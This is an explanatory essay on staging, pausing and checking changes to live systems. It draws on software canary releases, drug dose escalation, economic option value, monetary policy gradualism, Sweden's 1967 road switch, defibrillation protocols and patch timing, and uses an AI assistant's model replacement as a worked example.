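# Staging, pausing and checking repeated changes to running systems

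## What is a staged change to a running system?

In a staged change, people alter a running system in limited steps and check it before taking the next one, because they cannot predict with confidence what the whole change will do. Clinical researchers use this method to raise the dose of a new drug, and software firms use it to release new code. It matters most when the system must keep running during the change, as with a hospital patient, a payment network or a busy website.

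Suppose a company's AI assistant handles a million conversations a day with customers who want to track a parcel, dispute a charge or change an address. The company wants to replace the model behind the assistant with a newer one that did better in its tests. It could switch every conversation to the new model tonight, or it could send 1 percent of conversations, about 10,000 a day, to the new model from Monday, leave the rest with the old one, and look at the results on Thursday.

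The assistant is a live system, meaning people depend on it while somebody changes it. Replacing its model is an intervention, which is any deliberate change to a live system, including a repair, a dose, an update or an undo. Restoring the old model is also an intervention and can also go wrong. The 1 percent trial is a stage, one bounded part of the intervention. Its exposure is the number of people, machines or transactions the change can affect during that stage, in this case 10,000 conversations a day.

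Thursday's decision is a gate, a decision point between stages with a stated condition for going on. The condition might be that customers don't reopen more complaints after talking to the new model than after talking to the old one. The days before the gate are soak time, which gives effects time to appear. Software firms also call it "bake time". Google Cloud's *About rollout sequencing*, a manual page for customers running software on Google's machines, gives the example of a community bank. The bank's administrator lets a new version run for 14 days in a testing environment and 7 days in a staging environment before it reaches the systems that serve customers.

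Someone also has to check the system during the wait. Google's *Introducing two-step control plane minor upgrades with rollback safety* describes a procedure for upgrading the software that manages a group of servers. The operator can complete the upgrade by hand once satisfied that the servers are stable. If the operator does nothing, the upgrade completes automatically when the soak time runs out, even if nobody has checked the servers.

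Some results call for action before Thursday. Before Monday, the company writes down its stopping rules, which specify what will make it halt at once, such as a single case in which the new model gives one customer's address to another. Drug regulators have developed detailed stopping rules. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, which covers the first trials of a new drug in people, sets minimum stopping rules for healthy volunteers. Dosing stops after one serious adverse reaction in one person, or after severe but non-serious reactions in two people in the same cohort (a group that receives the same dose). Each rule must also specify whether the stop is final or temporary.

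If the rule fires, the company rolls the assistant back to the earlier model, but this can't undo the effects of answers that customers have already read.

### Staging by population, by size and by time

The 1 percent trial is staging by population, in which a few customers get the whole change and everyone else gets none of it. In drug trials the usual form is sentinel dosing, in which one volunteer receives the drug before the rest of the cohort. Amazon's cloud division releases new code in a similar way, according to an article by its engineer Clare Liguori that Amazon Web Services (2021) reprinted in comments to a US standards agency. Each wave of a release starts on "one box", such as a single virtual machine, which typically serves at most a tenth of the requests in its area. The first wave goes to a region with few requests, to limit harm. The second goes to a busy region, where customers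 will probably use every new piece of the code.

Staging by size gives the target a small amount of the change first, such as a low dose of a drug. The European Medicines Agency wants a trial's protocol to state the largest permitted increase in dose from one cohort to the next, and wants the increases to reflect how steeply the effect rises with the dose and how uncertain that relationship is. The company can't give a conversation half of a new AI model, because each conversation goes to one model or the other, but it can expand the new model's powers in steps. For a month the model might only draft replies for staff to send. Then it might send them itself, then issue refunds of up to 20 dollars, and later up to 200.

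Staging by time means making the change for a limited period, checking the results, and then trying again. The company could give every conversation to the new model for an hour on Tuesday, switch back, read the transcripts, and try three hours on Wednesday. Where there is only one target, such as one patient or one reactor, the change can't be staged by population, so operators have to rely largely on staging by time. However, this leaves no unchanged part of the system for comparison during each attempt. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a handbook chapter on releasing software, warns against judging a release by comparing the whole system before and after it, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in the measurements. People use many services differently at weekends, so a service that changes on a Monday will look different from the day before even if the new code has no effect.

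The three are easy to combine. In a first human trial, researchers often give one volunteer a low dose, wait and observe before giving the rest of the cohort the same dose, and review the data before giving the next cohort a higher dose.

### Trying again on the same target

Suppose Thursday's results are good enough to continue. The company can now give the new model to customers who have never used it, or run it again with the customers who had it from Monday. These options look alike on a schedule, but in the second, the effects of the first run carry over. If the new model wrongly promised a customer a refund on Monday and the customer writes again on Friday, the model reads that promise in the history before it answers. If the company has adjusted the model in the meantime, a bad reply on Friday might come from the adjustment or from what happened on Monday, and it may not be possible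 to tell which from the transcripts.

Drug researchers use a washout period, a wait long enough for an earlier dose to clear before the next one. The European Medicines Agency allows a volunteer to join a higher-dose cohort only after a suitable washout, and only if that volunteer met none of the criteria for leaving the trial. In software, the effects of an earlier change can remain in stored data. Before a release, Amazon's engineers check whether the new code writes records in a format that the current code cannot read, because the two versions run side by side for a while and the old code would also have to read those records after a rollback.

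Repeating a change on new targets avoids the effects left by the first attempt, but what was learned from that attempt still applies. If a dose level meets a trial's rule for stopping dose increases, the agency's guideline does not allow researchers to repeat that level. Any further cohort the protocol allows gets a lower or intermediate dose.

New targets are also not always as untouched as they seem. Google's engineers describe a client that sends two requests in a row. The new version answers the first, and its answer changes the content of the second, which goes to the old version. In the assistant example, a customer might get a wrong order number from the new model and repeat it an hour later to the old one, whose reply then looks like the old model's mistake. The company can reduce this mixing by keeping each customer with one model for the whole trial, but can't eliminate it while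 both models write to the same customer records.

### Testing before and verifying after

The company still has reason to be cautious even though the new model did better in its tests. Testing happens before a change reaches the people who depend on the system, usually in a copy where a failure hurts nobody. Verification means checking what the live system is doing after the change.

Tests fall short partly because nobody can list in advance every situation a system will encounter. Brooker (2022), in an essay on software deployment, calls the real world "more complex and weirder" than the most ambitious testing programme. He adds that a new component in an old system can change how the whole system behaves. For example, the new model might answer every test question well but pass slightly more customers on to human staff, so that by noon the wait for a person is two hours. Testing the model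 alone would not reveal that delay.

Load is also hard to imitate. Engineers can generate artificial traffic, which reaches most of the code, according to Google's chapter. It covers the system's possible states less well, because made-up requests lack the caches, cookies and half-finished work of a real service. It can also be dangerous on some systems, such as a billing system, where it could charge real customers. If engineers leave out the dangerous paths, those paths go untested. Slowness typically appears only under heavy use, so a release at three in the morning gives little evidence of how the system will perform at noon.

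A shadow run partly closes the gap. Engineers copy real inputs to the new version (Google calls this "teeing") and discard its outputs, while the old version continues to serve users. The setup is often complicated, and if both versions share a cache, each warms it for the other, which makes the new version look faster than it is. When the system is an assistant, customers cannot respond to the new model's replies because they never see them. After the first exchange, the copied conversation therefore follows the old model's replies, and the company does not learn how it would have gone with the new model.

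Staged changes still need testing. Tests can cover events that three days of live traffic may not include, such as an attack, a supplier outage or a customer writing in Welsh. Amazon's unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, can simulate unexpected errors from other services, and some of its teams also generate large numbers of possible inputs to see whether any cause an internal failure. Tests also find ordinary faults before customers encounter them. Google's engineers expect testing to give reasonable confidence in a release before the first real user sees it, and they treat a limited live trial as a supplement to testing.

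### The canary

Software engineers call the small part of the live system that receives a change first the canary. The name comes from coal mining. Smithsonian Magazine recounts that John Scott Haldane, a British physiologist, investigated an explosion at Tylorstown Colliery in 1896, blamed carbon monoxide, and proposed taking small animals into mines as a warning. The animal was at first a mouse. *Progress in State Medicine*, a column in the journal *The Hospital* of August 1898, reports that "Dr. Haldane's mouse test" greatly helped the people who explored the Snaefell mine after a disaster there, since a mouse reacts to the gas much sooner than a man. Haldane has a weaker claim to the use of canaries than to the general principle. Mental Floss' *The Dark History Behind the Phrase 'Canary in the Coal Mine'* notes that he began to mention birds only in the early twentieth century, when others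 were already writing about canaries in pits, and repeats a claim that Austrian miners kept them as early as the 1690s.

Mines used canaries because they performed better than pigeons or mice. The Colliery Guardian (1913) reported that pigeons were not sensitive enough and that mice were more sluggish than canaries and harder to affect. Nautilus' *When Canaries Actually Worked in Coal Mines* (2025) reports that a 1911 British law required larger mines to keep small birds and that the government did not announce the end of the practice until 1986.

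Google's chapter defines canarying as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change, together with an evaluation that helps engineers decide whether to continue the release. Releasing a change gradually without evaluating it is not canarying. The evaluation compares the canary with the control, which is the rest of the service, still running the old version. Suppose a new model fails in 20 percent of its conversations, and the canary receives 5 percent of a service's million daily conversations. Then 10,000 conversations fail each day instead of 200,000. The failure rate across the whole service is 1 percent, which might pass for an ordinary bad day. The company has to separate the figures by model to see that the new model fails 20 percent of the time and the old one almost never does.

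Canaries in mines gave warning because they were more sensitive than the men, but a software canary is no more sensitive than the rest of the service. It warns only because it gets the change first and somebody is watching it. It can also harm the control, since the two usually share databases and networks. If both get worse together, comparing them won't reveal the problem, so Google's engineers advise checking the service against fixed targets as well.

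Somebody must also decide how much worse than the control the canary may be. If the limit is too strict, the company gets false alarms, checks that stop a harmless change. If it is too loose, it gets false passes, checks that let a harmful change through. (Amazon's article uses "canary" for something else, artificial requests that run against a service all the time to see whether it still works.)

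### What the choice of stages depends on

Whether the company should use stages at all, how small it should make them, and how long it should wait between them depend on how uncertain the change's effect is, how soon the effect shows, whether anyone can undo it, and what would be lost by delaying.

Correcting a spelling mistake in the assistant's greeting and replacing its model are both interventions, but only replacing the model could have very unexpected effects. The European Medicines Agency asks for precautions in proportion to the uncertainty and possible risks, so a drug whose action is poorly understood is tested more cautiously than one closely related to a familiar drug.

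Changes differ in how soon their effects show. The Colliery Guardian's account of the mining experiments describes a man who breathed the same bad air as the test animals for 20 minutes and left with little discomfort. An hour later he was very sick, so a gate at 20 minutes would have passed him. Drug trials can have the same problem over days. The agency's guideline considers a protocol that requires 48 hours of safety data before the next dose increase, and a significant reaction that arrives on day seven. With the assistant, a crash shows within seconds, but wrong advice about a warranty shows only when the customer tries to claim, perhaps months later.

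Undoing a change does not necessarily undo its effects. The company can restore the old model in minutes and recover a mistaken refund with some effort and embarrassment, but it can do nothing about an address that a stranger has already read. When an effect cannot be undone, a fast rollback protects only the people the change has not yet reached.

Delay also harms customers, who live with the old model's faults until they get the new one. If the old model has a security hole, each day of soak time gives attackers another day to exploit it. Amazon's typical release takes four or five business days to reach every region. For an urgent fix, its engineers shorten the waits but keep every stage. They also require very experienced colleagues to review the change and people to watch the rollout, which would normally run unattended.

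## When is it better to act in stages, and when all at once?

Pausing before the next step is worthwhile only if the people deciding might learn something that would change their decision. If the company in the assistant example plans to give every customer the new model regardless of Thursday's figures, it has no reason to wait for them. Economists began to put a value on this kind of learning in the 1970s, when they studied land that a government could clear but not restore.

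### The value of finding out first

The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a handbook on appraising public policies, uses the example of a forest that can be kept or cleared for farming. The income from crops is fairly certain, but the forest's value is not, because nobody knows yet whether its species hold valuable genetic information. In an ordinary appraisal, the choice is between clearing the forest now and keeping it for good, whichever has the higher expected value. This leaves out the option of keeping the forest for now, finding out more, and then deciding.

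In the handbook's figures, a government that waits and then keeps the forest gets 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. If it waits and then clears the land, it gets 140 either way. Waiting therefore lets it keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one, so it gets 140 from a poor forest instead of the 60 it would get if it had promised to keep the forest whatever happens.

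Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) and Claude Henry (1974) brought this gain into economics. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible step. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the proof that it can't be negative. Someone who chooses after learning the facts gets the better option in every case, while someone who chooses beforehand gets one option in all of them. For two options A and B, the average of the better result is at least as high as the better of the two averages:

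E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

The two sides are equal when the same option would win whatever the facts turned out to be. Learning is then worth nothing.

In Fisher's model the facts arrive with the passage of time. In a live system, people usually have to expose part of the system to the change before they learn anything, so the information has a price. Suppose a change will reach 100 units, which could be customers, machines or patients. With probability 0.9 the change is good and brings a gain of 10 a unit. With probability 0.1 it is bad and causes a loss of 100 a unit. Made all at once, it is worth

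0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −100.

Now suppose one unit gets the change first, and a perfect check shows whether it is good before the other 99 get it. A bad change then costs 100 instead of 10,000, and the plan is worth

0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 100 = 890.

Real checks miss things. If the check catches 60 percent of bad changes and never stops a good one, the other 40 percent go on to harm all 100 units:

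0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10,000) = 494.

If a check catches a share q of bad changes, the plan is worth −100 + 990q, which reaches zero when q is just over 10 percent. Even a poor check can therefore be enough for this change to break even.

These sums are also the largest losses from delay worth accepting. Without staging, the best option is to leave the system alone, which is worth 0, compared with −100 for changing everything at once. If each day of waiting loses 50 in benefits, the 60 percent check justifies a wait of nine days but not ten.

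The answer depends heavily on how likely the change is to be bad:

| Chance that the change is bad | All at once | One unit first, perfect check | One unit first, 60% check | Most to pay for delay with the 60% check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 890 | 989 | 949 | 59 |
| 5% | 450 | 945 | 747 | 297 |
| 10% | −100 | 890 | 494 | 494 |
| 50% | −4,500 | 450 | −1,530 | nothing |

The 60 percent check is most useful when a change has about a 9 percent chance of being bad, because that is where the choice between acting at once and not acting is closest. The check rarely makes a difference when a change is almost certainly good. If a change is as likely to be bad as good, so many bad changes pass the check that the company should drop the plan or find a better check.

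A positive value of learning is therefore not enough to justify waiting. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives the rule that a decision-maker should act now if the expected net gain from doing so is larger than the quasi-option value plus the value of still being able to act later without new information. Traeger also corrects Fisher, who had argued that quasi-option value is the same as Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's option value for business investments. Quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures how much waiting adds over the better of acting now and never acting, so it is zero when acting now is best. The figures in the last column of the table are of this second kind.

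There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice. In a study of Costa Rican forests reported in the OECD handbook, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, warn that the general advice to keep more options open when the future is less certain has a weak economic basis, because uncertainty also has other effects, such as making people want to save more. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, however, finds that the advice holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

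The arithmetic above also assumes that waiting does no lasting harm. The OECD's handbook gives climate change as a case where waiting does. A government that postpones action avoids spending money it can't recover, but the warming that happens meanwhile may be just as hard to reverse as the spending.

### Acting at less than full strength

In the worked example, each unit gets the whole change or none of it. With a drug dose or an interest rate, people can also choose how strongly to act. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, asked how strong an action should be when its effect is uncertain.

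Suppose there is a gap g between where a system is and where it should be. Someone takes an action of size u to close it. Each unit of action has an effect that averages b but varies around that average with variance s². The action leaves a gap of g minus the effect, and the aim is to make the square of that remaining gap as small as possible on average. Squaring makes one large miss worse than several small ones, and it treats overshooting and undershooting alike. The expected squared gap is

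(g − bu)² + s²u².

The (g − bu)² part is the miss to expect if the action has its average effect. The s²u² part comes from doubt about the effect, and it grows with the size of the action. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

−2b(g − bu) + 2s²u = 0, so u = g·b/(b² + s²).

If the effect is certain, s is zero and the best action is g/b, which closes the gap completely. With b = 1 and s = 0.5, the best action is g/1.25, or 80 percent of g/b. If the gap is 10, an action of 10 closes it on average but has an expected squared miss of 25. An action of 8 falls short by 2 on average, but its expected squared miss is only 4 + 16 = 20.

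Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, states the same result using the ratio of the average effect to its standard deviation. When that ratio is 2, as here, the best response is 80 percent of full strength, and when it is 1, 50 percent. Williams stresses that this is still a strong response and that uncertainty does not justify doing nothing. He also finds that someone with two tools should use the better-understood one to its limit before using the other.

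In his speech *Gradualism*, Bernanke (2004), then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, compares the problem to that of a golfer who leads a tournament on the last hole but has an unfamiliar putter. The golfer can still win after an extra stroke but not after a disastrous one, so it makes sense to hit the ball softly and finish with a second putt.

Brainard's result applies only to doubt about how well the action works. It doesn't apply to a central bank that knows what its interest rate does but is unsure what shocks will come, as a Banque de France article points out. His formula also covers only a single action, with no chance to see the result and act again. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends it to many periods and finds that gradual adjustment is generally best there too.

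### Reasons to act more strongly

Bernanke also changes his example so that the advice reverses. If the hole is on a raised plateau and a weak putt will roll back down and out of bounds, the golfer should hit the ball harder than usual. The putter is just as unfamiliar, but falling short is now worse than going too far.

Doing too little is also harmful when a problem may keep itself going. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a paper from Australia's central bank, uses a simple economy in which part of each period's disturbance carries over into the next. Brainard's caution was right when the policymaker was unsure only about how well interest rates worked. But when the only doubt was how much of the disturbance carried over, the best response was stronger than it would have been with no doubt at all. The policymaker overshoots if less carries over than expected,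 but that error soon fades. An undershoot happens when more carries over, so it lasts and the losses add up over many periods, which makes overshooting the better risk.

Other economists reject Brainard's use of averages because someone facing a new situation may have no basis for assigning probabilities. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) describes an alternative called robust control, which means choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. If the gap is again 10, and all we know is that each unit of action closes between 0.5 and 1.5 units of it, an action of 8 might close only 4, leaving a gap of 6. An action of 10 can miss by at most 5 in either direction, and every other action has a larger worst case. Someone who plans for the worst case therefore acts at full strength, whereas Brainard would act at 80 percent.

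In more realistic models, planning for the worst can call for even stronger action. Onatski and Stock (2000), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, report that policies designed this way, called robust policies, were in most but not all cases more aggressive than the policy that would be best if the model were certain. Barlevy (2009), in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, argues that aggressiveness is not a general feature of robust control. Whether planning for the worst calls for stronger or weaker action depends on what the worst case is. If an overdose would be fatal, for example, it calls for a smaller dose.

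Caution can also fail because people anticipate it. The Banque de France article summarises work by Dupraz and colleagues (2023) on a central bank that is known to be cautious. Firms expect the bank to leave inflation above target, so they raise prices more, which adds to inflation. In the extreme case, the bank raises interest rates as far as it would have without caution, and inflation is still further from target. The argument could apply to any live system whose users can guess the next stage and act on the guess, but not to a reactor or a database, which has no expectations about its operators.

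Within about a year, the Federal Reserve tried both cutting interest rates in stages and cutting them quickly. Jefferson (2024), the Fed's vice chair, describes this in a speech, *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*. As financial markets came under strain in September 2007, the Fed cut its main interest rate by half a percentage point, and then by a quarter point at a time. In January 2008 it sped up, cutting the rate by three quarters of a point at an unscheduled meeting. By June inflation was well over 2 percent and rising, and the Fed paused. When the crisis deepened in September, it quickly cut the rate to nearly zero and took extraordinary steps to support the financial system. Jefferson concludes that in a crisis a promise to do whatever it takes will probably work better than a promise of cautious steps.

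That judgement rests on one episode, and we can't know what would have happened if the Fed had kept cutting by quarter points. The pause in June also had a sensible reason at the time. Still, the episode shows why a tool's limits matter. Interest rates could not go much below zero, and Jefferson thinks the prospect of being stuck there encouraged the Fed to act assertively while it still could. He also describes a case where waiting worked. In the late 1990s, many officials expected low unemployment to push up prices. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, suspected that new technology was making the economy more productive, and he persuaded colleagues to wait one more meeting and see. Inflation fell below 2 percent while employment grew by 9.3 million jobs.

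### Steps too small to learn from

An action can help close the gap, and its result also shows how well the action works, which helps with every later decision. Brainard's formula accounts only for the first benefit. Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this problem dual control, because each action both steers the system and tests it. These purposes can conflict, because the action that steers most safely today may be too small for its effect to be distinguished from everything else going on.

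Suppose people expect an action to have an effect of 1 per unit, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and other influences move the result by about 2 in either direction regardless of the action. After an action of size 1, the estimate of the effect per unit has an error of about 2, so combining it with what people already knew reduces the standard deviation only from 0.5 to 0.49. After an action of size 8, the error is 0.25 and the standard deviation falls to 0.22. The small step is safer, but people learn almost nothing from it that would help them decide on the next step.

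Edward Prescott (1972) studied this problem over several periods. He found that someone very unsure of a tool's strength may do well to use it more boldly at first than a one-period calculation would suggest, because what they learn improves later decisions. David Kendrick's 1982 paper on the subject, *Caution and Probing in a Macroeconomic Model*, is named after the two motives. Bernanke makes a similar point about the golfer, who learns more about the putter from a few moderately firm strokes.

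A company makes this mistake with its assistant if it lets the new model write only greetings for a month, sees no complaints, and concludes that the model is safe. The company has learned nothing about how the model handles refunds, so the first stage that includes them is as risky as it was before the trial.

Probing is worthwhile only if there are later decisions to improve, and the people exposed to a bold first step may not be the ones who benefit from the lesson. What people learn can also go out of date. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* notes that more data may sharpen an estimate, but that the quantity being estimated often changes in the meantime. People can also learn more from a step without making it bigger, by exposing more units or watching for longer, which the next section covers.

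### When the halfway state is worse than either end

All of this assumes that a system can run safely with a change half made. Sweden's roads could not when the country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Swedes had kept to the left until then, although neighbouring Norway and Finland drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, the usual position for driving on the right. Voters had rejected a switch by a large majority in a 1955 referendum, but parliament approved one in 1963.

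Having a few drivers switch from the left to the right first, as a canary, would have been dangerous. If a share x of drivers keeps right, the rest keep left, and two drivers meet at random, the chance that they are on a collision course is 2x(1 − x). That chance is zero when everyone keeps to the same side, but it would have been 18 percent if 10 percent of drivers had switched first, and 50 percent halfway through the switch. The trial would have shown only that mixing the two rules kills people, which everyone already knew. Switching one county at a time would have moved the conflict to the county borders, where drivers would have had to change sides at every crossing.

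So the whole country switched together on Sunday 3 September 1967. The authorities banned most private traffic during the night, and for longer in Stockholm and some other cities, where crews needed more time to alter junctions. At ten to five in the morning, the vehicles still on the road stopped, moved to the right and waited, and at five they drove on. Accidents fell after the switch and later returned to about their earlier level. People probably drove more carefully for a while, since a lasting benefit from driving on the right would not have faded.

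The Swedes did prepare in stages before that morning. Workers put up new signs and kept them covered, bus companies bought vehicles with doors on the other side, and a long publicity campaign told people what to do. All of this could go ahead while everyone still drove on the left. The switch itself had to happen all at once, because it wouldn't have been safe for some drivers to keep left while others kept right. A change can go out in stages when the old and new versions can run side by side. Amazon's engineers make sure of this before a release by checking that old code can read the records written by new code.

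### When the check itself does harm

In some emergencies, the system gets worse while people check it. In ventricular fibrillation, a common kind of cardiac arrest, the heart quivers instead of pumping blood. An electric shock can end the quivering, and chest compressions keep some blood moving in the meantime. Under the international guidelines of 2000, rescuers gave up to three shocks in a row and checked the heart rhythm after each one to see whether they needed another. In the terms used here, each shock was a stage and each rhythm check was a gate.

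Rescuers stopped compressions during the checks. In revising its guidelines in 2005, the American Heart Association noted that the three-shock sequence on automated defibrillators could leave up to 37 seconds between the first shock and the next compression. Newer defibrillators ended the fibrillation with the first shock in more than 90 percent of cases, so an immediate check usually found no need for another. Even a successful shock seldom restores a useful heartbeat at once, so these patients still needed compressions. The check helped perhaps one patient in ten but interrupted blood flow in all of them. The 2005 guidelines therefore called for a single shock, followed immediately by about two minutes of compressions and then a rhythm check.

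The evidence that this saved lives is mixed. Rea and colleagues (2006) studied ambulance crews in King County, Washington, who made a similar change. The time from shock to compressions fell from about 28 seconds to about 7, and survival to hospital discharge rose from 33 to 46 percent. But the study compared patients treated before and after the change, and other things may have changed too. Jost and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial in France with 845 patients. The new protocol shortened the pauses, but about 43 percent of patients in each group survived to reach a hospital ward. Survival to discharge was 13.3 percent with the new protocol and 10.6 percent with the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new protocol also changed other parts of the treatment, so the trial did not test the rhythm check alone. It is well established that the checks stopped compressions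 and that blood flow falls when compressions stop, but it is much less certain how many patients died as a result.

Guidelines still recommend the single shock. European guidance, however, allows up to three quick shocks when the arrest begins in front of staff, in a patient who is already on a heart monitor with a defibrillator at hand, because the staff can check the rhythm on the screen almost at once. Elsewhere, rescuers give two minutes of compressions after the shock before checking the rhythm.

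### When waiting leaves the rest open to attack

Software companies face a similar problem with security patches, which fix flaws that attackers could use to break in. A faulty patch can crash the machines it was meant to protect, which is a reason to try it on a few first. But every machine that waits stays open to attack, and releasing the patch can put those machines in more danger, because attackers can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. Brumley and colleagues (2008) built software that did this automatically, and for several Microsoft programs it produced a working attack within minutes. They warned that releasing a patch gradually lets the first recipients attack everyone still waiting.

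The worked example can show when a wait is worthwhile. Suppose again that there are 100 machines, that a bad patch costs 100 a machine, and that a break-in costs the same. One machine gets the patch today and the other 99 wait a day. If p is the chance that the patch is bad and q is the chance that the day's check catches a bad one, the wait saves an average of 9,900 × p × q. If h is the chance that attackers break into any one unpatched machine that day, the wait costs an average of 9,900 × h. Waiting is worthwhile only if

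h < p × q.

If one patch in a hundred is bad and the check catches 60 percent of those, the company should wait only while the daily chance of a break-in is below 0.6 percent for each machine. The chance may be far lower than that before anyone knows about the hole, but it can be far higher once attackers have a working method, and then the company should patch everything immediately. The threshold is lower if a break-in does more damage than a bad patch, as it often does, because engineers can usually remove a faulty patch but can't recover stolen data.

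Beattie and colleagues (2002) did this calculation more fully, using records of real patches. The risk from a faulty patch fell over time as other people found the faults, while the risk of a break-in rose, and they suggested 10 and 30 days after release as the best times to install. Those figures come from a time when attackers worked more slowly. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked computers around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, nearly two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. Most of the delay in installing the patch was due to neglect, but a deliberate wait of the same length would have left the machines just as exposed.

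For urgent fixes, Amazon keeps every stage but shortens the waits. This compromise makes most sense when a bad patch causes noticeable problems quickly. A patch that stops a machine from starting will do so within minutes, so a company can try it on a few machines for an hour and catch the worst fault without leaving the rest vulnerable for days.

### Which conditions favour which course

It is better to act in stages when the change could do serious harm, a small part of the system can run with the change beside a part without it, and the effect on that small part shows soon enough to act on. Stages are especially valuable when the harm is permanent and delay has few drawbacks. A new drug with an unknown action and a new model for the parcel company's assistant both meet most of these conditions.

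It is better to act all at once when the old and new versions can't safely coexist, when too small a change would let the problem grow, when checking would be a greater burden than the errors it would catch, or when the change is so well understood that no plausible result would stop it. How soon a decision-maker needs to act can change within days, as it did for the Federal Reserve in September 2008. A decision to go slowly therefore needs a rule for when to abandon it. For example, a company might set a level of attacks at which it will abandon its staged release and patch every machine that night.

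Often nobody knows which set of conditions applies. Williams (2025), in *Uncertainty and Robust Monetary Policy*, borrows the engineering idea of fault tolerance. He advises central banks to test each policy against every plausible account of the economy and avoid any that would be disastrous under one of them, even if the result is slightly worse under the others. A company that can't tell whether its patch is faulty or an attack is coming could use the same reasoning. It would be disastrous to patch every machine at once if the patch is faulty, or to wait two weeks if the attack comes. Patching a few machines in the morning and the rest by evening is unlikely to be the best plan in either case, but it limits the damage in both.

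## How large should each step be, and how long should the pause last?

The size of each step and the length of the pause depend on each other, because small steps taken in quick succession can do as much harm as one large step if their effects appear late.

### Acting before the last step has shown

Suppose an operator wants a gauge to read 3. Each unit she adds raises the reading by 1 three steps later, but she doesn't know about the delay. At every step, she adds a unit if the gauge reads below 3.

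| Step | Gauge reads | Operator adds | Units in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

By the time the gauge reads 3, she has put in five units, so the system ends at 5. If she then removes one unit at each step while the reading is too high, the delay makes her overshoot again, and she stops with 1 unit left. If she keeps correcting this way, the system swings between 5 and 1 indefinitely, even without any outside disturbance.

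The overshoot comes from the steps she takes after she has added enough but before the gauge shows it. If an effect takes a time D to appear and she acts once every P, she takes D/P − 1 steps too many (rounding D/P up to a whole number). Here that is 3 − 1 = 2. Adding half a unit at a time would halve the overshoot, and she would end at 4. To avoid overshooting, she has to make P at least as long as D. If she waits three steps after each unit, she stops at exactly 3, but she doesn't see the gauge reach 3 until step 10.

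The pause therefore has to be longer than the time a change takes to have its effect plus the time needed to measure that effect and get the result. A blood test that takes two days to come back adds two days to the pause.

Many effects build up gradually. A drug's half-life is the time the body needs to clear half of a dose. A person who starts taking a daily tablet reaches about half of the eventual blood level after one half-life and about 97 percent after five. If a doctor measures the level after one half-life, finds half of what she wanted and doubles the dose, the level will eventually reach twice what she intended. The thyroid hormone levothyroxine has a half-life of about a week, and doctors usually wait around six weeks before they test again and adjust the dose.

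The operator could also reach 3 without pausing by counting the units she adds, but only if she knows how much each one raises the gauge. If one unit might raise it by 2, or by 5, she has to see its effect before she adds another.

### How people handle delay

People tend not to count even when counting would work. Sterman studied this in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), a working paper that became a well-known journal article in 1989. He used the Beer Distribution Game, a board game developed at MIT in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill incoming orders and order more beer from the next player up the chain, and the beer takes several weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case that a player owes but can't deliver costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, then eight for the rest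 of the game.

That one change caused large swings. On average, the factory's orders peaked at 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. Stocks ran out, then piled up far beyond their starting level. Teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that Sterman ran on a computer, using the same limited information the teams had.

He fitted an equation to each player's orders to estimate how much of the beer already on its way the player had taken into account. The average was 34 percent. One factory manager ignored it completely and ordered two-thirds of the missing stock each week, for three weeks before any of the new beer arrived. The orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory's stock later reached 69 cases. Another factory manager counted everything on order and made up about a third of the shortfall each week. This manager's orders varied less than the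 orders the factory received.

The best version of the computer's rule made up the whole shortfall every week, but it also counted all the beer on order. The players therefore caused trouble by ordering the same missing beer again while the first order was still on its way, not by placing large orders.

Most players blamed the customers. When asked to draw customer demand after the game, they typically drew a steep rise and a collapse, and some didn't believe the true figures. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, ran a similar game in which all the players knew the probability of each level of demand. The swings still occurred, so uncertainty about customer demand can't fully explain them.

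Sterman had records from 48 games but kept only 11, with 44 players, because of bookkeeping errors in the others. Players tended to do slightly worse in the discarded games, so the remaining games probably make people look a little better than they were. It is less clear how far the result applies outside the game. Sterman doubts that individual managers forget what they have ordered. He thinks the problem is more likely when many firms respond to the same shortage without knowing each other's plans. Two engineers who adjust the same server, or two doctors who treat the same patient, could make this mistake even if each keeps a perfect count of their own actions.

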